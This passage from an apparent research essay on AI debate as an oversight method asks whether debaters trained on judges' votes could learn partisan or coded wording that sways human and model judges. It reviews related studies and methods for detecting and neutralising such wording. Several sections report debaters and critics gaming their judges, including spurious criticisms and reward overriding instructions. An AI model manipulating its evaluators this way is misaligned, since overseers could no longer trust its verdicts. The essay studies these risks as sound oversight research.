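| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added a reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
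| Anchoring | Rearranged information to exploit first impressions | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legalistic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect. The plan allowed only 80 judges for each style, so the intervals are too wide to show whether one style works better than another.

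Of the four styles, jargon is the closest to partisan vocabulary, because the debater makes the same points from the same evidence in different words. Like partisan vocabulary, it also suggests something about the speaker, in this case expertise. But the interval for jargon includes zero, so the study's best evidence is for the four styles combined. That pooled figure doesn't measure style alone, because the verbose debaters gave an extra reason, which a judge could sensibly have counted.

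### Selected debates and fictional crimes

The researchers also chose their debates in a way that probably made the effect larger. Before recruiting people, they had six language models judge the plain and altered versions of each debate. They kept the debate only if the alteration moved at least one model towards the altered side and moved none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version and tested that. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from debates that had already swayed at least one model, and a randomly chosen piece of jargon might have a much smaller effect.

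This selection makes the result more relevant to trained debaters, though, because training also tries many versions and keeps what works on a judge. The result suggests that rhetoric selected on model judges can also work on people, which matters if developers train debaters with model judges and then rely on human judges.

Detective stories also represent political debates poorly because each story has a right answer and physical clues that point to it. Among the 242 judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Physical clues can't settle a question such as whether to tax inheritance, so style may affect verdicts more in political debates.

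The question about the quarterback's mother also doesn't involve party loyalty. In a political debate, judges may hold firm opinions that style can't shift, or they may respond more strongly because the words remind them of their own side. Liu and colleagues did not tailor the styles to individual judges, and they left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. The effect of partisan wording depends on both the judge's existing beliefs and how well the style matches the judge, so their result could overestimate or underestimate it.

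### Judges who start with an opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied how far debate can overcome what judges already believe. They used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone who falsely believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, will probably also doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

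Human judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one answer, a format called *consultancy*, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate result is encouraging, but the judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it. Judges who were less confident beforehand improved about 4 points more than confident ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that undecided judges are easier to persuade.

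Language models gained much less from judging debates. Without any induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. One reason may be that the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

The researchers also told model judges to hold a true or a false belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly if its belief was true (from 91.4 to 93.4 percent) and fell if it was false (from 13.1 to 8.1 percent). Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but reached only 20.2 percent with a false belief. These judges may have been following the instruction to answer from an assigned viewpoint, so a model told to act like a Republican could be a misleading substitute for a Republican judge.

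Carro and colleagues deliberately avoided polarised political questions. People hold strong beliefs about these questions, but they often have no agreed answer, so a change of mind can't be counted as an improvement. The researchers plan to study them separately, measuring bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged contested factual claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups, from 64.2 to 71.1 percent among the mainstream judges and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among the sceptics.

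Hearing an opposing speaker seems to have especially helped judges who began with the right answer. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges kept the right one only 39.5 percent of the time. In debates, where one speaker always argued for the wrong answer, they kept it about 87 percent of the time, as calculated from the published results. Evidence probably explains the difference, because two models that rated the transcripts classified 67 percent of the debates as relying on conflicting evidence. Building rapport, encouraging empathy and telling stories were rare.

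That is weak reassurance about coded wording, because the ratings had no category for partisan vocabulary and the debaters were ordinary GPT-4o models that nobody had trained to win votes.

### Debaters who know the judge's politics

In a second experiment with the Covid-19 claims, GPT-4o played judges with the age, education, political stance and pandemic beliefs of the human participants. When the debaters knew these details and could tailor their wording to them, the judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent when the debaters didn't know them. If tailoring had mainly helped the wrong side, accuracy should have fallen.

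But the experiment can't show that tailoring had no effect. Both debaters received the description, so any advantages may have cancelled out. Rahman and colleagues also did not report whether the debaters changed their vocabulary for a conservative judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied how debaters adapt to a judge, but only in which side they chose to argue. The four models often switched to the side that a described judge would like, but rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. To identify those views beforehand, the researchers repeated and rephrased each question and kept only the questions that got stable answers.

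A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, with instructions to stay objective instead of playing the described person. All four debaters won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions could explain this apparent paradox. Chat models may share many moral views, so the judge often already favours the position a debater believes. The debater would then win more often with that position even if its arguments were slightly worse. The researchers had each model argue both sides and swapped the order of the speeches, but neither precaution removes the influence of the judge's opinions. A test of partisan wording would face the same difficulty, because a debater's words and its position tend to be associated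 with the same party.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI agents explicitly labelled as Republican, Democratic and neutral debate climate change, gun violence, immigration and abortion. The two partisans tried to win over the neutral agent, and another model rated every agent's attitude after each round. Neutral agents stayed closer to the Democrats, and Republicans often moved towards the centre.

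The agents' positions, arguments and labels all differed at once, so it is hard to tell from these results how much wording mattered. A more useful comparison comes from debates in which the researchers ran the agents on different models. The neutral agent did not move closer to the partisan that ran on the same model. It might have done so if a familiar writing style were enough to persuade a model. But two chatbots' writing styles differ far less obviously in their politics than two parties' vocabularies do, and no agent in these debates had to pick a winner.

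### How votes can teach coded wording

A debater doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone in order to learn coded wording. Suppose that when it argues for repeal, it writes "death tax" with probability *p* and "estate tax" otherwise. If the two phrases win average vote shares of *r*D and *r*E, its expected reward is

*p* × *r*D + (1 − *p*) × *r*E

This grows with *p* whenever *r*D is larger than *r*E, so a training method that increases the reward will make "death tax" more common, whatever the reason for the extra votes. The judge might find the phrase clearer, react to how it frames the tax, or assume the writer is an ally. The effect can occur even if the debater has no concept of a party and isn't trying to sound like a member of one.

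Even a small advantage from a phrase can be enough to affect training. Suppose the phrase adds 5 percentage points to the vote share and eight votes decide each reward, as in the training by Kenton and colleagues. If the votes are independent and evenly split, the share varies by chance between debates with a standard deviation of about 18 points. The 5-point advantage would then reach twice its standard error after about 100 debates with each phrase. Real debates also differ in their arguments, so the true number is higher, but a training run can include thousands of debates.

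A debater with no information about its judges learns whichever phrasing does best on average. If the prompt describes the judge, or the judge's question gives a clue, the debater can learn different phrasing for each audience. If the judge is always the same model, the debater can learn that model's particular preferences, which may not match either party's.

Training has already produced unwanted rhetoric. Kenton and colleagues had to curb long attacks, and they describe a similar mathematics project by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. Better answers therefore don't prove that the arguments are honest.

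Other results suggest that a good debate format can limit such habits. With the word limit in place, the model that Kenton and colleagues trained with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. With the critic, the judge also stayed reliable for much longer. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for that. In another experiment, training a critic to convince the judge with the help of correct answers worked only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change with any argument.

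The same project gives a reason not to rely on instructions. When the researchers prompted their model to behave badly, training still made its answers more accurate, so the reward outweighed the prompt. Similarly, a prompt telling a debater to avoid partisan wording might stop working if that wording kept winning votes.

None of these projects reported partisan vocabulary emerging from training, and mathematics problems would give it little chance to appear. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which style to use, and stress that they did not study whether a model would learn such styles by itself.

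### Errors that judges share

Adding judges can improve accuracy only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 65 percent of the time, and a majority of seven is right 71 percent of the time. If all seven react to the same phrase in the same way, their majority is right no more often than a single judge.

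A 2026 paper on judge hacking by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata centres on this concern. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of it, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also think the worst case matters more than the average one. An example of a worst case is a debater that searches for a phrase the judge can't resist. Most experiments use arguments that nobody optimised against the judge.

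Carro and colleagues found that the best method among human judges was a vote weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Panels of identical language models did not improve when they grew from three judges to seven, and discussion could make them worse. In the seven-judge panels, outvoted judges who were right gave up the right answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong accepted it only 8.6 percent of the time.

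Panels that combined different models and personas showed the reverse pattern (11.1 and 27.8 percent), and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. For political debates, this suggests choosing judges from both parties, since a phrase that pleases one party may irritate the other. But the experiment varied the models and personas together, and its questions were about science, so it can't show that a politically mixed jury would resist partisan wording.

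### When the position suggests a party

A debater's position on most political questions is evidence of their party, whatever words they use. In the 2017 Ipsos poll, 81 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats would have abolished the "estate tax". A judge who started at even odds and knew only that a speaker wanted repeal should therefore be about 61 percent sure that the speaker was a Republican (81 / 132), so vocabulary could still add a lot of information. It could add almost none in Congress, because all but one of the speakers in the 2015 House debate took their party's side.

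Researchers would need debates that pair each position with each vocabulary to separate the effects of wording and position. The table shows what should happen when a debater replaces "estate tax" with "death tax".

| Judge | Debater's position | If the phrase is only a frame | If the phrase is only an identity signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Repeal the tax | Gains votes | Gains votes |
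| Republican | Keep the tax | Loses votes | Gains votes |
| Democrat | Repeal the tax | Gains votes | Loses votes |
| Democrat | Keep the tax | Loses votes | Loses votes |

Real phrases probably both signal identity and frame the issue. Suppose that with Republican judges, saying "death tax" gains 6 points for the debater who wants to repeal the tax and loses 2 points for the one who wants to keep it. If the frame helps one position as much as it hurts the other, averaging the two changes cancels the frame's effect and leaves an identity effect of 2 points. The frame adds 4 points for the first debater and subtracts 4 for the second.

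One practical problem is that a defender of the tax who says "death tax" may seem to be mocking the phrase, as Mike Thompson did in the House. Another is the number of judges needed. At the precision Liu and colleagues achieved per judge, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as theirs would require about 1,300 judges, and estimating the effect separately for each party would require about twice as many.

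### If both debaters use the same words

A debater's advantage from using certain wording may disappear once the other side copies that wording. For example, a phrase might raise a debater's share of the votes from 50 to 55 percent if only that debater uses it. Each side does better by using the phrase whatever the other does, so both adopt it and the split returns to 50–50. This could happen quickly in setups like that of Kenton and colleagues, where one model plays both roles, because whatever the model learns in one role is available in the other.

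Copying a phrase works only if it suits both positions. A debater defending the estate tax can't freely call it a death tax, because the name undermines its case. It could use Republican vocabulary for other things, but in tests by Sloman and colleagues, human readers barely noticed most partisan words that weren't well-known political terms. So the debater whose position already fits the judge's party would keep some advantage.

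The Covid-19 experiment can't show whether tailored arguments cancel out, because both debaters had information about the judge. Researchers could test this by giving that information to only one debater.

### An opponent who objects to the wording

An opponent could also tell the judge how the wording might affect the verdict. In the detective debates, the 88 judges who correctly identified the side with the altered style chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Noticing the style may have made them discount it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and a judge who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased.

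Only about 30 percent of the judges who saw an altered debate identified the right side, so most would have needed the opponent's help. But because the researchers kept the opponent's speeches unchanged, the rebuttal answered the plain version of the argument and couldn't mention the jargon or the fallacies. The 8.6-point shift is therefore the effect of the style when the opponent doesn't challenge it.

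Objecting also leaves less room for argument. The human judges recruited by Carro and colleagues read debates with turns of at most 100 words. In that format, a 25-word complaint about "death tax" would take up a quarter of the opponent's turn, leaving less room to discuss who pays the tax.

The judge also could not take a complaint about partisan wording at face value. Training on judges' votes rewards a debater for making this complaint whenever judges believe it, whether or not it is fair. The critic trained by Wells and colleagues learned to make spurious criticisms of mathematics, where a judge can check the working. It is much harder to check a claim that an opponent is trying to sound like a Republican.

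### Judges who know the speaker is a machine

A careful judge who knows that both speakers are AIs, and that the organisers assigned their positions, would not treat partisan wording as a clue to the speakers' views. But a phrase could still appeal through its associations or the persona it creates, as some theories of coded language allow. None of these debate experiments compared judges who thought a person had written the speeches with judges who knew that a machine had. The effects of jargon and verbosity don't help to settle whether partisan wording works only when judges take it as a clue to the speaker's views, because a long or technical argument can impress a judge who knows that a machine wrote it.

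Knowing that the speaker is a machine could give partisan words a new meaning. Some judges believe that chatbots lean left. A Republican judge who believes this might take "death tax" as a sign that this system is fairer than the others, and trust it more without thinking of it as Republican.

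## Finding and removing partisan wording

Suppose a debater arguing for repeal of the estate tax wins before a panel of Republican judges, and the organisers suspect that the debater's vocabulary helped. They can search the transcript for known partisan phrases, use a classifier to predict the debater's party, or change the words and see whether the verdict changes. Only the last method tests whether the words influenced the judges.

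### Phrase lists

A word list takes little effort to use, and anyone can check its matches. Organisers could take partisan phrases from studies of Congress. For dog whistles, they could use the glossary of 340 entries and more than 1,000 variants in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023).

A program that matches phrases can't distinguish a coded use from an ordinary one. "Cosmopolitan" is sometimes a hostile code word for Jewish people, but it can also describe a city or name a cocktail. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the innocent meanings of most entries in their glossary of dog whistles may be more common than the coded ones.

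The political leaning that a phrase signals can also change. In 1988, the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton, the prisoner in the Bush campaign's attack on Michael Dukakis, were extremely conservative on average. After critics called the attack racist, the members who mentioned him were soon more liberal on average. His name was still on the list of partisan phrases, but it no longer indicated a conservative speaker.

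A list also misses any code that its compilers haven't heard of. Mendelsohn and colleagues were outsiders to nearly all the groups they studied, and insiders have little reason to reveal their codes.

### Classifiers

A classifier estimates a writer's party from a whole speech. It can use clues that no list would include. For example, Lee and colleagues found that everyday words revealed writers' politics to GPT-4o.

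Its main weakness is that it doesn't separate position from vocabulary. A debater assigned to argue for repeal will look Republican in any wording. To avoid this, testers could have the debater argue for repeal 500 times before a judge described as a Republican and 500 times before one described as a Democrat, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of speeches apart. If the classifier does no better than chance on new speeches, the debater probably isn't adapting to the judge. If the classifier is right 70 percent of the time, the debater is adapting something, and the log odds of each word would help show whether that includes its vocabulary.

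This comparison would miss a debater that uses the same partisan wording for everyone. It could also raise a false alarm, because a classifier can pick up differences that human judges never notice.

### Swapping the terms

In an invented exchange about the estate tax, debater A writes, "The death tax can force a family to sell its farm." Debater B replies, "The estate tax exempts the first $15 million, so very few farms will owe it."

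The tester changes "death tax" to "estate tax" in A's speech and leaves the rest alone. One group of Republican judges reads the original and another reads the edited version, because people who have already voted can't judge the debate afresh. The votes might look like this:

| Wording in A's speech | Judges | Votes for A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| "estate tax" | 200 | 104 | 52% |

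The phrase seems to have gained A 6 points, but the margin of error for groups this size is about 10 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 judges in each group, the margin would fall to about 3 points and the same result would be convincing.

Model judges make the test much easier to run, since they can judge the same debate many times without remembering it. However, a model may change its answer even when the wording stays the same. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each of their multiple-choice questions five times, Qwen 3.6 27B gave contradictory answers in 10.9 percent of cases on questions with contested terms. The tester should therefore rerun the original debate and also test a neutral edit, such as changing "force" to "compel". If these runs change as many verdicts as the partisan swap does, the partisan term has no special effect.

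The test covers only the words that someone thinks to swap. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had a language model suggest pairs of contested terms and then reviewed them, and a tester could do the same. But swapping single terms would miss a signal spread across a whole speech, such as a habit of describing one party's politicians more generously.

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the phrase gained votes as a frame or as an identity signal.

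### How well models decode coded language

A language model might find coded wording that isn't on any list by inferring what it implies. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 for the meaning of 480 terms from their glossary, using 12 versions of a prompt. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning 8.5 percent of the time when the prompt neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted at a secret, and 54.3 percent of the time when the prompt included both a definition and the word "secretly". It could therefore explain many codes that it missed without those cues.

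*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) used 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The table compares the accuracy of Google's Gemini, the best model overall, with that of paid online workers.

| Task | Workers | Gemini, given examples |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a dog whistle | 66.8% | 86.7% |
| Identify it | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 73.5% |

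The model did better even though the workers could choose their answers from a list. But it failed to define about a quarter of the cases correctly.

Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by giving models a word and its hidden meaning and asking which of about ten sentences used it that way. GPT-4 did best, particularly when the researchers kept only the answers it gave consistently in repeated runs. They used this method to build the Silent Signals dataset of 16,550 coded uses from Reddit and Congress. The method largely filters out innocent uses, but only for codes that somebody has already identified.

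de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied vocabulary that is closer to an identity signal. They collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. Experts on each group decided whether seeing someone use a given word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the person belonged to the group.

The best model, Llama 3.3, identified such words with an F1 of 64.4 percent for Stormfront and 80.0 percent for Incels. The Incels score was higher partly because the forum's users build many words from the same parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the score fell to 71.0 percent.

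Context helped the model far more with defining words than with spotting them. Llama defined 44.7 percent of the Incels words correctly when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3 percent when also given full instructions and ten posts that used the word. But when models had to identify in-group language, example posts led them to label more words as in-group, including words that were not. De Kock and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt named the forum the posts came from. If a prompt says that a speech was written for a Republican judge, a detector might likewise label ordinary words as Republican code.

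The newest of these tests, *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), had three models look for coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Some prompts also described the ways people disguise a meaning, such as respelling a word, replacing it with an emoji or hinting at it. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.5 to 84.3 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 82.2 to 83.2 percent. Descriptions that covered fewer methods sometimes made the models less accurate than they were with no description.

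With the fuller description, GPT-5.4 also found more of the coded expressions in the posts (62.3 percent, up from 48.3), but a smaller share of those it flagged were actually coded (70.7 percent, down from 79.1). This trade-off varies between models. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a test on Chinese online reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right most often when it flagged one.

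Most of these codes hide something, such as an insult or the name of a drug, so a model can succeed by working out what the writer means. "Death tax" has no hidden meaning, so recognizing it as partisan requires information about who tends to say it. The scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well models would spot partisan wording in a debate.

### Searching for new codes

People often replace a coded term once outsiders recognise it, so lists of these terms are always somewhat out of date. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether programs can find the replacements. A program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles known to be in it, and has to find the rest.

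Older methods look for words that appear in contexts similar to those of known codes. The researchers' system, EarShot, compares whole posts. It represents each post as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and finds the posts most similar to those containing known codes. A language model then lists any dog whistles in these posts. In another version, a filter discards posts that seem harmless, and a second program extracts important words from the rest.

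The table gives the best scores out of 100 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision than to recall.

| Collection | Posts | Older methods | EarShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, with a dog whistle in every post | 16,000 | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Gab, a far-right social network | 300,000 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Twitter, where most posts had none | 7 million | 2.5 | 4.6 |

On Twitter, one version of EarShot found 60 percent of the remaining codes, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions matched the glossary. Some of the others may have been real codes missing from the glossary, but a human reviewer would still have had to read them all. The systems missed emoji, recent codes, and phrases such as "Federal Reserve" that are usually innocent. Sasse and colleagues used small models, so current ones would probably do better.

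The filter is a particular problem for partisan wording. It usually looked for hate speech, and a post about the "death tax" contains none.

A debater in training might also settle on a phrase that appeals to one model judge but that no human group has used as a code. Testers couldn't find such a phrase by starting from known codes, but they could look for words that become more common during training, or that the debater uses more for one kind of judge, and try those words in a swap test.

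### Rewriting in neutral terms

If partisan wording affects verdicts, an editor could remove it before the judge reads the debate. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested two kinds of rewriting on ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. One headline called one of President Trump's policies an "attack on the Civil Rights Act" and "a license to discriminate".

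In the first study, an AI model replaced only emotionally charged words, so "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The 176 Republican participants saw some headlines in the original wording and others in the new wording. The changes had no significant effect on how biased against conservatives the headlines seemed, how much participants trusted them or how open participants were to the writer's view. Other conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the new ones as slightly less biased, but judges in a debate would see only one version.

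In the second study, the model could rephrase whole sentences. It now described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives rated these headlines as less biased and trusted them more, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Liberals also trusted them slightly more.

The second study does not establish that neutral wording works if the rewriting goes deep enough. Its prompt asked for "a conservative communication style", so the model may have replaced a liberal signal with a conservative one. The new headline also makes a weaker claim, because it reports that some people see discrimination instead of asserting that the policy allows it. Conservatives could reasonably find that easier to accept whoever wrote it.

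The deeper rewriting also changed the meaning more. When conservatives compared the original and new versions, they thought a factual claim had been added, removed or changed in 38.1 percent of cases, compared with 24.0 percent for the word swaps. Changing "this is discrimination" to "some view this as discrimination" could lose a debater the argument.

Neither study asked readers to guess the writer's party, so they don't show directly whether rewriting hides it. Readers may often fail to identify it even in unedited text. Feroz and Kunst cite a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which people identified the party a language model was meant to represent only 46 percent of the time.

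Removing all bias is also difficult. In *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025), a model rewrote biased paragraphs from news articles, and five people checked each result. The best prompt removed all the biased language from only 44.8 percent of the extremely biased paragraphs.

Feroz and Kunst also repeated their experiments with AI models simulating the participants, matching each one's age, gender, race and attitudes. In the first study, simulated Republicans found the edited headlines clearly less biased and more trustworthy, although real Republicans had hardly reacted. All six models tested made this mistake. A swap test that uses models in place of Republican judges could therefore show an effect that doesn't occur in real Republicans.

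### Developers' rules on loaded terms

AI developers, like the Associated Press, have rules about political language. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that the company's model should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". Anthropic has also trained its models to answer so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. Testers could check for these identity signals by asking readers or a classifier to guess the model's side.

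Anthropic's published evaluation gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an argument in favour of each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It gave its own responses 94 percent for even-handedness, and two other grader models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, produced broadly similar results. But the evaluation doesn't grade partisan wording, so a model could score well with two equally good essays that are each full of their own side's vocabulary.

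OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing word choice. It uses roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. It measures five kinds of bias, including language that mirrors and amplifies the user's political stance and language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes.

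These two rules leave a model few options when a user asks about the "death tax". Repeating the phrase might reinforce the user's framing, while putting it in quotation marks might seem dismissive. It is probably safest to say "estate tax" without commenting on the user's term. OpenAI found that even the reference answers it had written as examples of objectivity did not get a perfect score.

Both sets of rules are for chatbots answering users, and Anthropic does not require developers who build on its models to follow its standards. A debater also has a different task, since it has to argue for one side.

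### When the name is part of the dispute

The strongest objection to neutral rewriting is that some disputes have no neutral term. People who disagree about abortion also disagree about whether to say "fetus" or "unborn child", because they disagree about whether it is a child. An editor who chooses either term takes a position on the question the judge is supposed to decide. A vaguer term doesn't always help, since one side may think leaving out "child" hides the most important fact.

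Researchers also have trouble finding neutral wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues needed neutral questions to compare with their loaded ones, and took them from national election surveys, the closest approximation they could find. Compared with these questions, loaded wording from one side shifted the models' answers by 0.74 points, while loaded wording from the other side shifted them by only 0.23 points. The models' own leanings may explain the difference, but the survey questions may also have leaned slightly to one side.

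One reply is that a debate only needs a term both sides accept, even if it isn't perfectly neutral. Anthropic wants its model to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, and organisers could apply a similar standard to the terms they choose. "Estate tax" would probably meet that standard, since Republicans such as Adrian Smith have used it while arguing for repeal.

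An accepted term can still lean towards one party, as "estate tax" does. If both debaters have to use it, neither can sound more Republican or Democratic than the other when naming the tax. But the name may still help the tax's defender by suggesting wealth, so a shared term reduces the identity signal more than the framing effect.

Abortion may have no name that both sides accept. Organisers could hold the debate twice, before separate but similar panels. Both debaters would use one side's terms in the first debate and the other side's terms in the second. If the same answer wins clearly both times, the choice of name probably didn't decide the result. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the organisers should report both verdicts, because reporting only one would mean choosing one side's terms.
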